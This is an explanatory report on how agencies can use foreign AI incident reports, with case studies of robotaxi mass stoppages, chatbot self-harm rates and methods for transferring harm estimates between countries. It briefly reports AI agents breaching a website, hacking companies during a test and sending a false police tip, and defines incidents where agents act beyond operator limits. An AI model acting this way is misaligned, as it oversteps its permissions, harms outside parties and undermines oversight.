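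The US federal government has demanded incident reports but has not yet made a rule requiring them. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that disclosing incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. One of its leaders is designing a reporting system. The meeting started the task force's 120-day working period, which runs until mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

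A day later, the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) issued guidance that is explicitly voluntary. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing among areas for future work.

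The guidance covers different events from the incident databases. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. These events count even if nobody outside the company is affected, so some would only be hazards under the OECD's definitions. Actions that an attacker caused through malicious instructions do not count. Reports of this kind could reveal dangerous behaviour before a product reaches any country, but they would contain little about a welfare agency's faulty algorithm or a hospital's misuse of a sound one.

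### Places with no duty to report

Compulsory reports are even rarer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China, for duties to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. It found no such duty in Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own but are subject to EU law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied had a binding reporting duty in force for AI providers. Authorities may still receive reports under laws the study did not cover, such as those on medical devices.

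The rules that do exist are often incomplete. Of the 27 reporting provisions the study found, 19 set out no consequence for failing to report. Only three gave both a deadline and a consequence: two in the EU and a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI used in their own work. None of the jurisdictions had a binding duty to report near misses, although such reports could have warned other countries before anyone was hurt.

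Some countries collect reports of AI problems through channels built for other purposes. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. South Korea's voluntary guidelines call for financial companies to report AI incidents that might grow into a wider crisis, including ones that have not happened yet. A monitoring team should therefore follow financial and cybersecurity regulators as well as AI agencies. But these channels usually keep their original reporting triggers, so a company may have no duty to report an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, however much harm it does.

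Schwab and colleagues also found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If three firms' chatbots fail in the same way, the authorities may receive three reports, or only one, without anyone noticing the pattern. A foreign agency that wants to learn about a type of system, not just one product, would have to compare the cases itself.

### Which reports a foreign authority can see

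California publishes its collision reports, so any country's transport ministry can read them. But SB 53 exempts the individual reports it requires from the state's public records rules, and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A home agency might learn from a summary that a kind of failure exists, but without the product's name and version it cannot tell whether it has the same system.

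Reports under the EU's AI Act are also generally confidential, but the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. A home country without such an agreement will usually have to wait until the company or an EU authority publishes something.

Companies keep incidents secret partly because they fear lawsuits, which also discourages them from pooling their incident records. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report could show a plaintiff what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. To address this, India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. That might bring in more candid reports, though companies would still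 have to trust that nobody could use them in court.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves, but not always promptly. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

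In another case, most of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the month OpenAI stayed silent, but would have done little about the two months Anthropic took to detect the false tip.

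A public agency buying an AI system can avoid some of these problems through the contract. It can require the vendor to send it a copy of any incident report the vendor files with another government, along with the product version and the number of users affected. The agency would then learn of a reported harm at about the same time as the foreign regulator. A regulator of consumer products has no such contract, so it would need a legal power to demand the same information.

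## Finding out what failed and how often

A report that robotaxis froze in Wuhan is too vague for another country's transport ministry to act on. The ministry cannot tell from it whether robotaxis in its own country have the same weakness, or whether to expect such a stoppage once a year or once a decade. Someone first has to work out the failure mode, which the ministry can look for in its own systems, and the harm rate, which it can apply to its own amount of use.

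### From a report to a failure mode

An agency would first confirm that the event happened, ideally from independent sources such as a police statement and a passenger's video. It would then ask what would have happened without the AI system, to check whether the system contributed. If a caller to the medical phone line died on a night when every ambulance was late, the system's ranking may have made no difference.

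Next comes locating the cause, which may lie in any of five places:

| Where the cause may lie | Example on the phone line | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It ranks women's heart attacks too low | Run recorded calls through it again and have doctors grade the rankings |
| Product design | The screen shows a rank but not how uncertain it is | Give nurses the same calls with and without the missing information |
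| Operator | Too few nurses work at night to review low rankings | Compare harms on well-staffed and badly staffed nights |
| Infrastructure | The phone network drops calls, and callers lose their place in the queue | Compare the network's fault log with the times of the harms |
| Institution | The rules let callers wait until morning on the system's word alone | Compare harms with those in a service that requires a nurse's review |

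A serious harm often requires more than one of these causes, such as a wrong ranking and the lack of a nurse to review it. The description of the failure mode should then include both. Noting who supplied the evidence for each cause also helps, because the company usually has the best data and the strongest interest in how people interpret it, while outside experts may be guessing.

Estimating exposure comes last, because the right measure depends on the cause. Two mass robotaxi stoppages, one in the United States and one in China, show how much an outsider can learn from these steps.

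### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. More than 1,500 robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

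Waymo explained the cause three days after the blackout, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and can usually cross without help, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that crossing is safe. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

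To see why a small power cut gives so little warning of a large one, suppose 20 remote workers each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, they hardly wait. If they send 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and the newest will take half an hour to reach the front.

On this account, the driving software mostly worked, since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut triggered the failure, but the causes were the product's design, which had cars wait in the road for an answer, and Waymo's staffing. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. City officials did not dispute the surge in requests, but the company would not tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic.

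Tech Brew reports that the mobile phone network was also down, which Waymo's account does not mention. If so, some cars may have been unable to reach a remote worker, and hiring more workers would not have helped them. A Stanford CIS analysis notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers who dealt with each car separately might have struggled to clear the jam.

### Wuhan, March 2026

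On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Other vehicles ran into a few of them, though police reported no injuries. For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

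The cause of the event is much harder to confirm than the event itself. Wuhan's police initially attributed it to a "system malfunction". The passenger heard an automated message in the car that gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presented the lost connection as fact. It said the loss had triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were, but it named no source.

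Baidu has not confirmed any of this. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found in July that neither the company nor the government had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the cause was still undisclosed in early September, although a Wuhan transport official had promised in April that the findings would become public.

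Lost communication is therefore the best-supported explanation, but a foreign ministry should treat it as a hypothesis. It does not by itself explain why only about a tenth of Apollo Go's more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan are known to have stopped. The others may have been off duty, or the fault may have affected only some of the connections. A ministry that relied on the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu would not find even this hypothesis, because the entry gives no cause beyond a "reported system failure".

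Whatever broke the connection, the cars then stopped in live lanes. Zhu notes that they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Any regulator can test for this part of the failure by cutting a car's connection on a closed track and watching what it does.

### Did San Francisco predict Wuhan?

Waymo published its explanation 98 days before the Wuhan stoppage, long enough for another company or regulator to act on it. Whether the explanation was a warning depends on how specifically one describes the failure.

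The Waymo and Baidu failures appear to have involved different faults. Waymo's cars met dead traffic lights and sent more requests than its staff could answer. None of the accounts of Wuhan mentions a power cut or dead traffic lights. Waymo's main remedy, a software update that gives its cars more information about power cuts, probably would not have helped Baidu's cars.

The two events look more alike when viewed as failures of central support. Tech Brew makes this comparison, noting that robotaxi companies run their fleets through shared cloud systems, so one problem can stop many cars at the same time. In San Francisco the support was too slow, and in Wuhan, if Zhu is right, the cars could not reach it. In January 2026, a regulator who understood the first event this way could have asked every robotaxi company what its cars do when they lose contact and how many cars it can help at once.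 The answers might have revealed the weakness in Wuhan.

But Tech Brew drew the comparison after Wuhan, when it was much easier to see. Nearly every robotaxi company depends on central support, and most had no mass stoppage in those months. Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's Chinese rivals, kept running normally. San Francisco was a good reason for regulators to test for the weakness, but they could not have predicted from it which company would fail or when.

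The Chinese system failure and the San Francisco outage were most alike in their visible result, but this is the least useful similarity. In both cities, many robotaxis stopped in traffic, and Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls the San Francisco outage "similar, albeit less dramatic". But robotaxis had been stopping in traffic for years. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), SFCTA had complained in January 2023 of unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours. A forecast that robotaxis would block traffic again somewhere was almost certain to come true, and no one could have learned from it what to fix.

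Someone who waits until after the second event to choose how broadly to describe the two events can nearly always find a description under which the first predicted the second. To score its warnings honestly, an agency should write down the failure mode when it issues each warning, in enough detail that a later event could fail to match.

### What regulators changed

In April, Chinese regulators responded by halting new permits for all robotaxi companies, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, though services outside Wuhan continued. Three national agencies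 told local governments to review their own safety arrangements.

The review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July. One of the first went to Momenta, for tests in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, notes that this permit did not allow a commercial service without a safety driver, and that other cities still had to do their own safety reviews. By early August, people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could call an Apollo Go car. Permits were reaching new cities by 30 November, when Pony.ai received one for road tests in Changsha (Monika, 2026, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*).

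A freeze of this kind keeps exposure from growing while investigators look for the cause, which makes sense when several companies may share the weakness. But it is poor evidence of what the weakness was, since China also froze permits in late 2024 after taxi drivers' fears for their jobs led to protests in Wuhan.

A draft national standard, finished in June, is more informative. It would require a car to handle the situation safely by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This addresses the dependence on central support, regardless of what broke the connection in Wuhan. It is unclear whether the stoppage prompted the rule.

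Regulators in Britain, the Gulf and the United States do not appear to have announced any change in response to the Wuhan stoppage, although they may have questioned Baidu privately. Apollo Go was already operating in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. It began road tests in London with Uber and Freenow in late July, four months after the stoppage, and plans to carry the public there in 2027. British officials had time to ask what caused the stoppage before the tests began, and they can still ask before the public service opens.

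California adopted relevant rules four weeks after the event in Wuhan, but the event cannot have prompted them, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had begun drafting them in August 2024 and settled the final text in February 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and clear their cars from emergency zones within two minutes of an order.

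### Choosing what to count

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025. Miles are a good measure of exposure to collisions but a poor one for the San Francisco stoppage, because a car can drive for years without meeting a dark traffic signal. The number of dark signals crossed is a better measure. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 that day, and more than 1,500 cars stopped for two minutes or longer, roughly one long stop for every five crossings. Another city could apply that ratio to its own power cuts.

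The ratio is very rough. It is not even certain what the 1,500 refers to, since The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages" and one car may have stopped several times. The definition matters even more. California now requires companies to report "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives itself away does not count. Under this definition the total for San Francisco might be nearer to the 63 retrievals than to 1,500. (The Assembly's paper states that the stopped cars ultimately completed their trips, which is hard to square with the retrievals.)

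The new reports should still be a great improvement, because the DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once, along with the total miles driven.

For Wuhan, the right measure of exposure would probably be the number of times cars lost their connection, including the losses they handled without trouble. Nobody outside Baidu has that figure. Apollo Go reports more than 240 million kilometres of fully driverless travel by mid-2026, but dividing one mass stoppage by that distance gives a nearly meaningless rate. With only one random event observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range.

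The 100 cars count as one event, a mass stoppage, and their number measures its severity. The formula for the chance of at least one harm, 1 − e^(−rE), assumes that harms occur independently, but these cars stopped together. Counting them separately would make the rate look more precise than it is. It would also lead a city to expect a few stalled cars regularly, when it is more likely to see none for a long time and then a hundred at once.

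### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more systematic way to turn reports into a rate. They begin by writing a monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" For San Francisco, it might be "Among Waymo cars that reach a dead traffic light, how many stop for two minutes or more per year?"

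The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. The method has four tiers:

1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Decline to estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

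The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Finally, the analyst compares the periods and places the harm on one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat to show a clear direction, the harm is "unclassifiable". The Wuhan case would almost certainly be unclassifiable. San Francisco has at most one usable period, but another large power cut would show whether Waymo's update had lowered the rate.

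### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The harm is therefore the response itself, whether or not the person acts on it.

Their search of the AI Incident Database found 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. That is at least a 5,000-fold increase, but the number of matching entries rose only from 2 to 12. Of those 12, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests, and three summarise many cases. Two of the summaries account for nearly the whole increase. One of these two is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The count jumped largely because OpenAI published that figure, so the jump is not evidence that chatbots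 had become more dangerous.

The OECD's monitor gave very different results. It had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. All these counts are minimums, so a change in them may reflect only a change in what people wrote about.

The researchers based their estimate on OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assumed that the same share applied to other chatbots. ChatGPT and these other chatbots together grew from about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were bad through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

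| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the trajectory is "mitigating". When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the weights were 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The label "mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because the estimate includes 1.6 million more bad responses in 2025 than in 2024.

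The result also depends on OpenAI more heavily than the two separate rows suggest. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from one company's tests of its own models, extended to all its competitors. Those tests used conversations that OpenAI considered challenging, so the estimate of millions of bad responses is probably too high as well. This approach is still far better than comparing 2 with 10,014, and a foreign agency could repeat it with its own user numbers, though it would first want to test whether the chatbots respond equally well in its language.

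The researchers decline to classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Phases instead of rates

Abraham and colleagues assess deepfakes by identifying the phase of the harm rather than its exact rate. Their six phases run from no recorded cases, through rare cases and rapid expansion, to harm that is "endemic", meaning persistently common, and then to harm that controls have contained or made rare. An agency can choose a response from the phase alone, such as closer monitoring while a harm is rare or audits once it is established.

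Researchers analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google searches to adjust for public attention. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, until the data ended. The researchers concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic without a distinct outbreak.

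This shows when the change began and whether it lasted, which a comparison of two years could miss. The label involves judgment, though. Under the full set of rules, the last period was endemic and mitigated, because the series was slowly declining. The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead, since nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. They acknowledge that the phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, which is weaker than a measure of risk. Their comparison with California's collision records shows that phases based on press reports alone can be badly wrong.

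The gap of about a year between the shift and the surge may overstate how much warning a country that deepfakes had not yet reached would have had. The researchers found the shift by analysing the whole series up to September 2025, but someone working in the spring of 2022 would have had only a month or two of unusual data. The study does not test how soon the method would have detected the shift.

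## Judging whether a failure will carry over

The simplest forecast is that a failure that caused harm abroad will cause harm at home at the same rate. The forecast of two harms a year on the home phone line rested on that assumption. Statisticians and philosophers have studied when the assumption is justified. They have mostly asked whether a treatment or social programme that worked in one place will work in another, but the same reasoning applies to harms.

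### Adjusting for a different mix of users

Two populations often differ in ways that anyone can count, such as age. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine an experiment in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. People in New York are older on average, so the overall effect there may be different. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can take the effects from Los Angeles and average them again using New York's mix of ages. With P for Los Angeles and P′ for New York, the formula is:

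P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. Σ means summing over all age groups. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula, and they call a result "transportable" if it can be calculated for the new population with a formula like this.

For harm rates, the same idea is simpler to write:

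R = Σ r(g) × s(g)

R is the predicted harm rate at home, r(g) is the source country's harm rate in group g, and s(g) is that group's share of users at home.

Suppose a companion chatbot sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves. These are made-up figures for the source country, where the chatbot is already in use, and for the home country, where it is about to launch:

| | Harms per million users abroad | Share of users abroad | Share of users at home |
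|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 120 | 20% | 5% |
| Adults | 20 | 80% | 95% |

The overall rate abroad is 0.20 × 120 + 0.80 × 20 = 40 harms per million users. The predicted rate at home is 0.05 × 120 + 0.95 × 20 = 25. An agency that copied the foreign rate would expect 60% more harm than the formula predicts.

The prediction of 25 depends on each group having the same rate in both countries, and on the foreign rates measuring harm that the chatbot caused. Pearl and Bareinboim start from an experiment, but people choose whether to use a chatbot. If it attracts lonely teenagers, some of them would have hurt themselves anyway, and an agency that attributes those cases to the chatbot will predict the wrong number at home.

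### When people in the same group fare differently

Local law and services can easily change the rate within a group. Perhaps the source country has a crisis line that answers all night, and many users in distress call it, while the home country's line closes in the evening. Or perhaps the home country requires a trained person to take over whenever a minor mentions self-harm. The share of minors at home is 5% in each row of this table, but the overall rate varies widely:

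| Situation at home | Rate among minors | Rate among adults | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as abroad | 120 | 20 | 25 |
| No crisis line at night | 300 | 40 | 53 |
| A person takes over when a minor mentions self-harm | 40 | 20 | 21 |

Without a crisis line at night, the home country has a higher rate than the source country even though far fewer of its users are minors.

An agency can't check everything, so it should start with the group that accounts for the most predicted harms at home. Adults account for 19 of the 25 harms predicted per million users at home, even though minors suffer 24 of the 40 abroad and would probably get most of the press coverage. If the true rate among adults at home is 50% higher than abroad, the overall rate rises by 9.5 per million, whereas the same error for minors adds only 3.

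Researchers can also choose the wrong groups. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn languages earlier in life, the unadjusted Los Angeles figure is the right forecast. If they differ because they are older, the researchers need to adjust that figure. They can't tell which explanation is correct from data on language skill alone.

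A chatbot company's records could mislead an agency in the same way, because they usually show the age users claim. Suppose 20% of users at home are really minors, the same as abroad, but three in four of them pose as adults to unlock features. The records show 5% minors, so the formula gives 25 per million. The true rate is still 40, because the real ages are the same in both countries. Among users recorded as adults, the rate is about 36 rather than the 20 the agency expected, because some of them are minors.

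Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing the causes of the outcome as a diagram with arrows and marking every point where the two populations might differ. If the mix of ages is marked, the agency needs to make the adjustment above. If the step from the chatbot's answer to the injury is marked, the agency cannot simply reuse the foreign rates. If every point is marked, nothing carries over. Leaving a point unmarked amounts to claiming that this part works the same way in both countries, and someone should be able to defend that claim. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers usually prefer to state publicly what could undermine their conclusions but keep their assumptions to themselves.

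*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains why adjusting for the mix of users is often not enough. The adjustment accounts for how common a factor is in each population, but populations can also differ in how strongly the factor acts, or whether it acts at all. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one country but hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. A forecaster who assumed that the lessons help in both countries would be wrong about the second, even after adjusting for how many pupils take them.

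### What else the harm needs

A cause seldom produces its effect alone. In *Evidence-based policy*, Cartwright and Hardie (2012) advise officials who want to copy a policy to look for its support factors, the other things that must be in place for it to work. Harms likewise have supporting conditions, which are features of law, institutions, users or infrastructure without which the failure does not lead to the harm. On the foreign phone line, one such condition was the rule that let low-ranked callers wait until morning without a nurse's review.

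The effect of a supporting condition is easier to see if the number of harms is split into three factors:

harms = exposure × failures per use × harms per failure

Suppose the foreign phone line ranked 20 heart attacks too low in every million calls, and half of those callers came to harm. That gives the 10 harms per million. If the system makes errors at the same rate at home, but nurses review every low ranking and catch 80% of the errors, four errors per million get through and two callers come to harm. With 200,000 calls a year, the expected number of harms falls from 2 to 0.4, and the chance of at least one in a year falls from 86% to 33%.

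However, a condition that looks the same in two countries may not have the same effect in both. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave children extra food and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators credited nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the decline. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, even though mothers had learned some of the lessons.

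Many Bangladeshi families used the extra food to replace the child's usual meals, which then went to someone else. Both countries taught mothers, but in Bangladesh mothers often had little say over what their children ate, because men did the shopping in rural areas and the mother-in-law ran the kitchen in many homes.

A nurse's review could likewise be less effective than expected. The rules at home might require one, but if nurses have 20 seconds per call or no authority to overrule the system, they may catch only 10% of the errors. The expected number of harms is then 1.8 a year and the chance of at least one is 83%, almost the same as with no review. But very different arrangements can also have the same effect, as Cartwright points out. A country where nurses approve every ranking without reading it could learn from deaths in a country that has no nurses on the line.

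A failure may also cause harm by more than one route. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) discusses a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. The tax could cut sales because people dislike the higher price, or because the price reminds them of the government's health warnings. The second route works only if people remember the warnings and connect the price with the tax. On the phone line, women might die because they wait too long for a doctor, or because a low rank convinces them that nothing is wrong and they stop looking for help. Shorter waits would protect a country against the first danger but not the second.

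Cartwright and colleagues also recommend looking for "derailers", which stop a cause from having its effect, and for anything that could disable a derailer. When the effect is a death, a derailer is a protection, such as the nurse's review. A target for calls handled per hour could disable that review. An agency therefore needs to ask whether a protection exists and what might stop it from working on a busy night.

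### The extrapolator's circle

All of this requires knowledge of the home country. An agency may need to know what would happen at home before it can tell whether two places are alike enough for a finding to carry over, and then it no longer needs the foreign evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, works through its main example, the cancer risk from aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould.

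Researchers knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but had not found the same effect in mice. They could not ethically feed the poisons to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break aflatoxins down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide without tracing the whole path from food to tumour in humans.

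Steel generally advises comparing the two populations only at stages where an important difference is likely, and preferably at a late stage that the whole effect must pass through. On the phone line, such a stage is what happens to callers after the system tells them to wait. The ministry can study this before the system arrives, because the existing service already has low-priority callers. It can find out how long they wait, who checks on them, and how often they give up.

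Khosrowi doubts that this method will help much with forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, researchers were trying to explain harm that had already happened, since people had eaten the poison and many had developed liver cancer. Before a new policy begins, it has no effects to examine. A country that has not yet launched an AI system is in the same position, so a foreign warning is hardest to judge when it would be most useful.

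Unlike a medical treatment, software can be partly tested before any patient depends on it. The ministry can run the system on recorded calls and count how often it ranks a heart attack too low. But the ministry cannot find out how often such an error leads to a death without letting patients wait. The home country can therefore measure failures per use itself, and needs foreign evidence mainly for harms per failure.

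Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for a similar situation, in which researchers measure an intermediate step in the new population and take the rest of the effect from the old one. Suppose tests at home show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers twice as often in the home language, for minors and adults alike. If each dangerous answer is as likely to lead to harm as it is abroad, the predicted rate doubles from 25 to 50 per million users. But users abroad may be more likely than users at home to have somebody to turn to after a dangerous answer, in which case 50 is too low.

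Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the extrapolator's circle as a matter of degree. The more an agency learns at home, the less the foreign evidence adds, and Khosrowi counts it as a failure of extrapolation if that evidence ends up irrelevant. This matters less to a ministry, because foreign evidence can still show it what to test. If its own tests find the fault, the foreign deaths may add little to the proof, but without them nobody would have thought to test how the system handles women's heart attacks.

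How much an agency has to know also depends on what it wants to predict. Khosrowi distinguishes between whether an effect will occur at all, whether it will be the same, and how large it will be. Predicting its size requires the strongest assumptions. A ministry deciding whether to put a nurse on the line may only need to know that deaths are possible, and it could waste months trying to determine whether the rate is 25 or 50.

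The missing knowledge is often qualitative. Researchers learned about the role of mothers-in-law in Bangladesh from anthropological studies, and Khosrowi recommends that economists use such evidence more. A ministry might learn more about its phone line from an afternoon with the night nurses than from another year of foreign incident reports.

### A checklist of differences

The three factors in the number of harms give an agency a way to sort the differences between two countries. For each difference, it can ask whether it changes the exposure, the failure itself or the harm that follows:

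| Difference | Exposure | Failure | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | A setting may switch off a risky feature | An update may remove the fault or add a new one | Little effect |
| Language | Fewer people may use a system that handles their language badly | Safeguards and accuracy may be weaker | Users may not understand a warning on the screen |
| Users | Their number and ages | How they phrase requests or describe symptoms | Whether they act on bad advice, and who can help them |
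| Operator incentives | Pressure to let the system handle more cases | Cut-offs that save money but miss urgent cases | Fewer staff to catch errors |
| Legal powers and remedies | The law may forbid a use | Little direct effect | Whether the operator can act before an appeal, and how quickly a victim can reverse the decision |
| Infrastructure | Poor connections limit use | A power cut or lost connection may trigger the failure | How soon an ambulance or repair crew arrives |
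| Existing safeguards | Age checks keep some users out | Filters block some bad outputs | A person may review the output before anyone relies on it |

The model version is a good first check because the vendor can report it in a day, and a corrected version at home may be enough to rule out the failure. The settings need a separate check because they can differ between countries that use the same version. After the Grok scandal, for example, X said it would block certain edits only where they were illegal.

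Language mainly affects whether a model fails. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a test built from questions by 155 African experts, which found that English-language tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Passing a safety test in English is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe in a country where people speak another language.

Legal powers mostly affect how much harm follows a failure. A system that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud does much more damage if the agency can stop their payments before hearing their side, even when the software is identical.

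Some rows also affect each other. For example, an operator under pressure to save money may cut the staff who provide a safeguard, so one that worked last year may be gone when the system arrives. This is why the date of each answer matters.

It helps to record each difference and its direction. Tang and colleagues' tool for matching past incidents to new products initially included no information on law or safeguards. After a study with 21 people familiar with AI, they added 13 features, including jurisdiction, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The expanded tool beat the simpler search in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%, but the judging criteria had also changed.

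The tool's original scoring formula also shows the risk of looking only for similarity. Each feature counts as 1 if the incident and the product match and 0 if they don't. Suppose nurses reviewed every call in the deployment where the incident happened, but the home country has no nurses on the line. If an agency scored safeguards this way and gave matches a positive weight, the lack of nurses at home would make the incident look less relevant, when it should make the agency more worried.

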